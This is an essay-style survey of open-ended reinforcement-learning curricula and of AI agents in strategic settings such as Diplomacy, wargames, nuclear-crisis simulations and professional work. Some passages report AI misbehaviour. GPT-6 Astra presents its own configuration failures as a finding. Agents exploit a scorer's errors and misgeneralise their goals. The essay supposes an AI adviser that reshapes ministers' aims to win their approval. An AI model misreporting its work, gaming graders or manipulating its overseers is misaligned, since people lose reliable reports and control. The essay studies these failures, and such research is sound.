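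Many later methods do not use the second agent. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimate of regret that compares the best return so far on a level with the return the learner now expects there. The program stores high-regret levels, revisits them often, and makes new ones through small changes such as moving an object.

The ATLAS method varies the instructions as well as the levels. An instruction might be "go to a ball, then go to a red square", written as a reward machine, the kind of reward with a small memory described earlier. Most random pairs of instruction and level are impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained on random pairs could solve almost none of the test problems, while those trained on high-regret pairs did far better. One version began with a single room, a single object and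 one-step instructions, and made all its harder problems through small changes to these. It performed about as well as versions that started from varied random problems.

Regret calculated from scores can fail to identify an agent that is close to succeeding. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from StarCraft battles. A squad gained a clear advantage in numbers, then stopped fighting effectively and lost to the last enemy unit. Its win rate was zero, the same as that of a squad that had not learned to fight. A model that could interpret video reviewed the recording and recommended more practice on the same battle, after which the win rate rose to about 80 per cent. Across the paper's experiments, choosing tasks this way worked better than choosing them by scores. The video model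 affected only the choice of battles, and the game still determined who won.

MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan (2024), *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, selects training opponents and environments together, because the opponent and environment that are each hardest on average may not be the hardest pair. It is designed for two-player zero-sum games.

### Millions of games in one world

DeepMind's XLand was an early large-scale test of open-ended learning (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). It is a three-dimensional world of platforms, ramps and movable objects. Each task combines a layout, a goal for each player and policies for the other players.

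Goals consist of simple relations that the computer can check, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a black pyramid, joined by "and", "or" and "not". About 200 of these relations give more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games, even if each goal has only three alternatives of three relations each. Hide-and-seek needs just one relation, since the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen. At each of a game's 900 steps, a player receives a reward of 1 if its goal is met and 0 otherwise.

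Before training on a candidate task, the program ran it ten times with the agent and ten times with a random policy. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably did better than the random policy, and the random policy did badly. Several agents trained in parallel with different thresholds for these tests, and the more successful ones passed on their thresholds with small changes. Training ran for five generations, and the best agent from each became a teacher and an opponent for the next. The first two generations earned reward for meeting a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore.

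The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. It earned some reward on 95 per cent of 11,746 new tasks, and the rest were impossible for people as well. This measures breadth more than mastery, because an agent earns some reward for meeting its goal in a single step of a two-minute game. Its median score was 112 per cent of a benchmark set by other trained agents. In one comparison, removing task selection cut the score on harder games by about 65 per cent.

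The agent showed habits that look strategic in three games it had not trained on, so it must have acquired them from other goals and other partners. In hide-and-seek, later versions of the agent kept getting better at both hiding and seeking. In another game, two players each needed a sphere, and only one of the spheres was contested. As training went on, the agent increasingly took the uncontested one, even though this did not necessarily earn it more. In a version of Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, it became more cooperative with copies of itself but tended to dominate weaker, earlier versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner.

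### Working out hidden rules in a few attempts

XLand varied the goals but kept the physics fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that differ from task to task. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. A task can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to discover which objects combine and which combinations lead to a dead end. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

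The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. Training used one to six attempts, which rewarded agents for using early attempts to learn the rules and later ones to exploit them. AdA adapts to a new task in context, with its weights fixed. One of the task-selection methods estimated regret from only the last attempt, which favours tasks that are still hard after some practice.

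AdA found solutions to new tasks written by people within minutes and then improved them, at about the pace of trained human players. Larger networks, longer memories and a wider range of training tasks all helped. An ordinary recurrent network, with no mechanism for retrieving particular past moments, could not adapt this way.

AdA received a description of its goal as input, along with the reward from its previous action, so it did not have to discover the goal itself. The games in ARC-AGI-3, which leading models have since solved, provide neither a goal description nor a reward after each action.

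### SIMA 2 practises on its own

XLand needed a language for goals in which a computer could test whether each goal had been met. Outsiders rarely have access to the information such a test requires in commercial video games. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) instead used a model to judge success from video.

SIMA 2 is an agent built on a small version of Google's language model Gemini. It sees the screen as a player does, operates a keyboard and mouse, and follows written instructions. It learned first from recordings of people playing video games, then through reinforcement learning on tasks that could be checked automatically. This training was necessary, since the larger Gemini Pro, which had no training on the games, completed only 7 per cent of the test tasks.

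The agent can then practise in a new game without human demonstrations. Given the current situation, one Gemini model proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. After the agent tries it, another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers task completion and unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team trains the agent on its scored attempts and repeats the process. The model that proposes tasks can also use the scores to concentrate on weak skills. The team adjusted the rubric beforehand to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

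The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in training. People new to the game completed about 32 per cent of a sample of tasks at their first attempt. The practice experiment used a fixed list of tasks, including gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds of practice it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours.

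However, the same model scored the agent during training and measured this improvement. An agent that had learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would show the same improvement, as the models trained on rubrics did when a cheap grader scored them.

A separate test did not depend on the scorer. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini proposed, the researchers guided it through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, so the practice had clearly taught it something about the game. But because people told it what to do next, the test measured how well it could carry out steps, not whether it could plan a settlement.

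The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 practised in photorealistic city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team then tested it in natural landscapes, with tasks like finding a red mushroom. According to the same scorer, it improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks, which suggests that its skill carried over to a new kind of scenery. The tasks mainly involved finding things and walking to them, and the team acknowledges that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning.

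### When practice makes an agent worse

A similar procedure failed badly in *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which used ten Game Boy games from five series, including Pokémon and Zelda. An agent could explore the first game in each series freely, but received no rewards, demonstrations or manuals. It then attempted 50 short tasks in that game and 50 in another game from the series.

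Ashok and colleagues had the open model Gemma-4-31B propose its own tasks, attempt them and judge whether it had succeeded. They then trained an agent to imitate the attempts it had judged successful. After this training, the share of test tasks completed fell from 40.7 to 22.6 per cent, and in Pokémon Crystal from 36 to 4 per cent. The drop was always larger in the game the agent had not explored. The researchers suspect that the model often labelled failures as successes, so the agent learned from failed attempts.

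This explanation fits the contrast with SIMA 2, whose scorer used a rubric calibrated on human preferences. But SIMA 2 had also learned from a large amount of human play, and no experiment has separated the two causes. Another method rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens, then had a language model study the most surprising episodes and write a guide to each game. The guides helped in some games and hurt in others, and the average rose only slightly, to 41.5 per cent.

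Ashok and colleagues also tested whether agents could play a whole game they knew little about, using two fan-made games, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. Leading models could recall almost every step needed to finish Pokémon Red, but less than 30 per cent of the steps in the fan-made games. In Pokémon Red, an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash obtained its first Pokémon, beat its rival and reached the next city within 100 rounds of decisions. In Pokémon Brown, the same agent wandered in and out of houses and never left the first town. Its apparent planning in Pokémon Red was therefore partly memory. A model that gives good advice about a famous historical crisis could also be relying on memory.

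These tests used smaller, cheaper models, so the low scores are weak evidence about what the most capable models can do. The drop in scores after practice is more informative, because it comes from testing the same model before and after.

Generated worlds are also hard when several agents have to work together. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) extends Craftax, the game that creates a new world for every episode, to several players. After a billion steps, a standard algorithm earned less than 15 per cent of the maximum reward. In a cooperative version, a miner, a forager and a warrior have to trade, because only the miner can dig up stone and only the warrior can make a stone sword. Of the three algorithms tested, the one that learned to trade most ended with the lowest total reward. It improved noticeably when the researchers added a reward for keeping up supplies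 of food and water, which otherwise brings benefits only much later. This solution depended on people knowing in advance that supplies were important.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent that scores perfectly on every training task may still have learned a different goal from the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the platform game CoinRun. Each level is a newly generated obstacle course in which the character starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin.

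During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor the first over the second. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, however varied their obstacles. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. The training levels need to include cases in which the intended goal and its proxies lead to different rewards.

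Choosing tasks by regret could help find such cases. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing on a level where a reward was available, so its regret there is high. The program would therefore return to such levels even if they were rare. This works only if the generator can produce levels with the coin in other places, so its designer has to vary the right feature, perhaps without knowing which one the agent has mistaken for the goal.

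Language-model agents receive their goals in words, which removes some of this ambiguity, but it is still hard to tell from their behaviour whether they are pursuing the stated goal. In some of the SIMA Team's earlier tests, an agent passed as soon as a certain message appeared on the screen, even if it had triggered the message by accident. The team now requires the message to stay on the screen for several seconds, and in some tasks limits what the agent may do afterwards, because an agent that recognises it has finished should stop.

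A failure of ability can look like a wrong goal. In Pokémon Red, Ashok and colleagues' agent kept trying to choose its first Pokémon when it already had one, because its long-term memory had failed. To show goal misgeneralisation, an experiment must create a situation in which the agent has the necessary knowledge and skill but uses them to pursue a different goal, as moving the coin did.

Strategic training could easily contain a hidden coincidence of this kind. If the side that ends up with more land also has the longer peace in every simulated conflict, an agent rewarded for lasting peace might learn to take land. It would perform perfectly until it met a neighbour that would start another war to get the land back.

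### General skill or one family of tasks

The new tasks in these experiments resembled the training tasks in important ways. XLand's test games used the same objects and physics as its training games, AdA's new rules took the same form as the old ones, and SIMA 2 walked through forests much as it had walked through streets. The results show that training on varied tasks produces skill across a family of related tasks. In XLand, this included some skill at dealing with other players, which nobody had trained directly.

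A task family could be much broader. Language models could write scenarios that involve bargaining, deterrence and deception, and play the other leaders. Nothing in the experiments suggests that agents would stop benefiting from the added variety. But the experiments don't show that skill at finding objects or crafting tools would transfer to diplomacy without such scenarios.

AdA's method of learning would be hard to transfer to politics outside a simulator because it relies on several attempts at the same problem, with a reward after each action and a reset between attempts. In some tasks, AdA could make mistakes that it couldn't undo, but the next reset erased them.

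The XLand agent improved through open-ended training without a single final objective, but it still needed a score for each game. AlphaZero had the same win condition throughout training, whereas the XLand agent faced a different one in almost every game. Its results could not be added up in any natural way, since a point in one game may be much harder to earn than a point in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore compared agents at several levels of performance, from their worst games to their typical ones, and preferred one agent only if it dominated the other across those levels.

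For a simulated political crisis, a model would probably assign that score, and selecting tasks by regret could then make the scorer's errors worse. Suppose the second agent in PAIRED has learned to write communiqués that score well whether or not they calm the crisis. Its lead over the learner will be largest in the crises where this trick works best. Those crises will have the highest regret, so the task-maker will produce more of them, and the learner will train mostly on crises where the scorer is least reliable.

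## Strategic tasks where success is not a single score

Training an agent on simulated crises and testing how well it handles them both require a scorer. Researchers have tested agents in negotiation, empire-building games, nuclear crises, staff exercises and professional work. These tests differ in how open-ended they are and in who or what judges the agent's success.

### Open negotiation with a fixed score

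Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Nothing binds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates with people by typed message. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

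Players could promise, threaten or propose anything, but the scoring was fixed. A player won by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. If nobody did, the score depended on how many each player held. An alliance was therefore useful to Cicero only for the centres it might bring, whereas a government may value an ally for decades.

Self-play was enough for AlphaZero's two-player games but not for Diplomacy, which has seven players. In a two-player zero-sum game, an unbeatable strategy is safe against any opponent. With seven players, there may be several stable ways of playing, just as driving on the left and on the right both work. An agent that has played only copies of itself may learn one that people don't use. Meta's researchers saw this in 2021 with an agent that learned a version of Diplomacy without messages, using no data from human games. It was superhuman in a two-player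 version, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human play.

Cicero's planning method therefore stays close to human behaviour. For each player it looks for a policy π that maximises

E[score] − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is a model of how people play, learned from recorded games, and the KL divergence measures how far π departs from it. Suppose people in some position support their ally 80 per cent of the time and attack it 20 per cent. The expected scores are 0.2 for supporting and 0.3 for attacking. With λ = 1 the method attacks 22 per cent of the time, with λ = 0.1 about 40 per cent, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. Cicero used this kind of calculation both to predict the other players and to choose its own moves. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan.

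A related agent, Diplodocus, combined reinforcement learning with the same pull towards human play, in the version of the game without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than everyone who had played more than two games. Reinforcement learning can therefore outperform people in a game of shifting alliances, given records of human play and an agreed score.

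### Several routes to victory

In the Civilization games, a player builds an empire over hundreds of turns. Civilization V offers several ways to win, including capturing the rival capitals, launching a spaceship, spreading a dominant culture and being elected world leader. These routes draw on the same resources, so a player has to choose among them and sometimes switch.

The player still has a single objective, because any of these victories counts as a win. A designer can give a reward of 1 for winning by any route and 0 for losing. A real government would care whether it gained influence through culture or conquest, but this reward doesn't distinguish between them.

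Agents have found these games hard for other reasons. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. Reinforcement learning agents did reasonably well in short exercises, but neither they nor agents based on language models made much progress in the full game. *Vox Deorum* (2025) gave language models an easier job in Civilization V, where they set the broad strategy and the game's own software moved the units. Over 2,327 complete games, two open-weight models were competitive with the game's computer players and had noticeably different styles. The study doesn't show how they would do against skilled people.

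### Wargames without a winner

Professional wargames are often run to answer a question, and the answer may matter more than who wins. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a review for Britain's Ministry of Defence, lists four uses: testing planned forces, exploring variations of a plan, developing new concepts and choosing equipment. For example, a game that reveals that a new radio fails in forests is useful whichever side wins.

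Goodman and colleagues treat a game's win conditions and the variability of its objectives as separate features that affect how hard it is to play. They rated StarCraft II and Dota 2, a team combat game, as more like wargames overall than chess or Go. On win conditions, however, simple Atari-style games were a better match than either. They also noted that all the most impressive results in games had required large numbers of simulated matches, and estimated the cost of one AlphaZero training run at more than $250,000. An exercise in which officers argue before an umpire for two days can't be run that many times.

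Language models make such exercises easier to study because they can play without special training for each one. They can also explain their choices, although their explanations may not give the real reasons.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed recent example is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

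On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a signal declaring its intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne assigned to them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

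A formula decided who won. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons. A side won outright when its advantage reached 5 points, and otherwise the balance at the end decided the game. The results, leaving out the games in which a model played itself, were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
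|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when a game had no deadline, but when defeat at a known turn was imminent, it escalated sharply and usually won. Against Claude, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effects of other scenario details. The overall ranking is less certain, because Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, and a player with an even chance in each game would do at least that well about 19 per cent of the time.

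At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that happened after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

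### Behaviour and quality

These results are much better evidence of how the models behaved than of whether they chose well, because the formula rewarded escalation. If one side put its nuclear forces on alert and the other fired tactical weapons, the side that fired gained ground. In a real crisis, that side might also lose its allies and trade, and kill people it wanted to govern. None of the game's victory conditions counted those losses.

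Payne assumes that the leaders' aim is the security of the state, perhaps with territory or power as a proxy, but notes that the code doesn't make this explicit. GPT-5.2 seemed to have another aim. In one game, it wrote that it wanted to recover territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne suggests that training on human feedback taught it to value de-escalation for its own sake. If so, its losses may reflect a different objective rather than poor play. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and one side slowly lost territory. A government that would rather lose territory than start a nuclear war might prefer that outcome to Claude's victories.

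The refusal to concede is also hard to interpret. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also have contributed, since a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory.

Prediction is one strategic skill in the study that can be measured without agreeing on an aim. In the games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are small on a scale that runs to 1,000, but the models did worse when an opponent's habits changed. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had made threats without acting on them and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's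 terms, these results test prediction but don't show how well a model judges what is worth fighting for.

No person played in these games, but other studies have compared models with people. Payne cites 2024 work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That is a good reason for caution about using such models as advisers, but to show that the models' strategy was worse, someone would also have to show that the experts' choices led to better results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) likewise evaluates models' tendencies, in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

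### Staff exercises at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team used Donovan, a planning tool based on GPT-4o, in a game about the Pacific. The tool recommended a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

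In another exercise, student strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation. The lead facilitator noticed that the students had not considered Taiwan, which was also missing from the tool's output. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the tool's omission to an inability to reason abductively, which they believe is inherent in the design of such models.

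The omission is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the students also missed Taiwan, and people are capable of abduction. Leading models have since worked out the hidden rules and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which requires forming hypotheses to explain unfamiliar events. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. The episode with the flawed plan is more useful, because it shows that an AI adviser can make planners slower to correct a mistake, which a test of the adviser alone would not reveal.

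### Paid projects and office work

There is far more evidence about professional work, where people judge the result without a formula. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as a success if the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent in the same comparison.

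Nobody can write a complete rule for what makes an animation good, so this progress is evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly only where a program can check the answer. But a freelance project comes with a client's brief, and evaluators can compare the finished work with a professional's version. No rival is trying to make the animation fail, and evaluators can judge it without waiting years.

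Some of the tasks set by Epoch AI, a research group, are closer to strategy. The group tests models on its own work, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. It grades them by the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent means that it could safely hand the task over. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

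The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A strategist could make a similar mistake by treating the failure of a badly prepared offer as proof that the enemy doesn't want peace.

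Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

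This result is less bleak than it sounds, partly because a mostly good report still fails if it misses anything the group would expect of an employee. Hong and colleagues had also dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the group removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

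### What a convincing test would need

No published experiment appears to show an AI system outperforming skilled people at a strategic task that has no agreed score. Cicero and Diplodocus competed against people, but in a game with fixed scoring. Payne's simulated crises included no human players, and the War College exercises had no independent measure of success. The lack of such a result is only weak evidence that AI systems lack the ability, because hardly anyone has run a suitable test.

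Human strategists are hard to compare for the same reason. Historians still argue about whether Robert E. Lee was a great general or one whose offensives lost men the Confederacy couldn't replace. The answer depends partly on what Lee should have been trying to achieve. Military academies still teach strategy and governments appoint people for their skill at it, so people can make useful judgements without an agreed score.

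The simplest test would have experts compare outcomes without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them, but if all the experts share the same priorities, their shared preferences become a single score. A better test would use several panels with different priorities. Suppose an AI team and a human team each handle the same 100 simulated crises, and two panels judge the outcomes. One panel cares most about deterrence and the other about avoiding casualties. Both panels prefer the AI team's outcome in 60 crises, both prefer the human team's in 10, and they disagree about the other 30. Each panel therefore prefers the AI team in at least 60 of the 100, so the AI team has a clear lead under either set of priorities, and the panels don't have to agree on how many casualties a gain in deterrence would justify.

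This design can rank the teams only when one is good enough to satisfy both panels. If the AI team wins more territory and the human team loses fewer lives in nearly every crisis, the panels will usually disagree. The test would then show only that the teams made different trade-offs.

The panels would also be judging simulated outcomes, which depend on the designers' assumptions about how opponents respond. In Payne's game, a more escalatory action usually gained territory. A game in which threats united the other side's allies could reverse the ranking of the models. Organisers could repeat each crisis under several sets of assumptions, or have human teams play the opponents. Human teams should play the AI team many times, because a strategy that surprises them in the first game may fail once they know it.

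If the aims can change during a crisis, the ministers who set them shouldn't be the only judges of the outcome, because an AI adviser might have persuaded them to want whatever it could deliver. The organisers could give another group of ministers the same facts without the adviser's messages, and ask them to compare the outcomes too. If only the advised ministers prefer the AI team's result, the adviser may have won their approval by changing their aims.

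Running 100 crises with human teams, human opponents and two panels would be expensive because it would take years of experts' working time, whereas Payne could run 21 crises for little more than the price of computing time. The exercise would also have to end at some point, and if it ended on the day the parties signed a settlement, the panels could judge the terms but would have to guess whether the peace would last.
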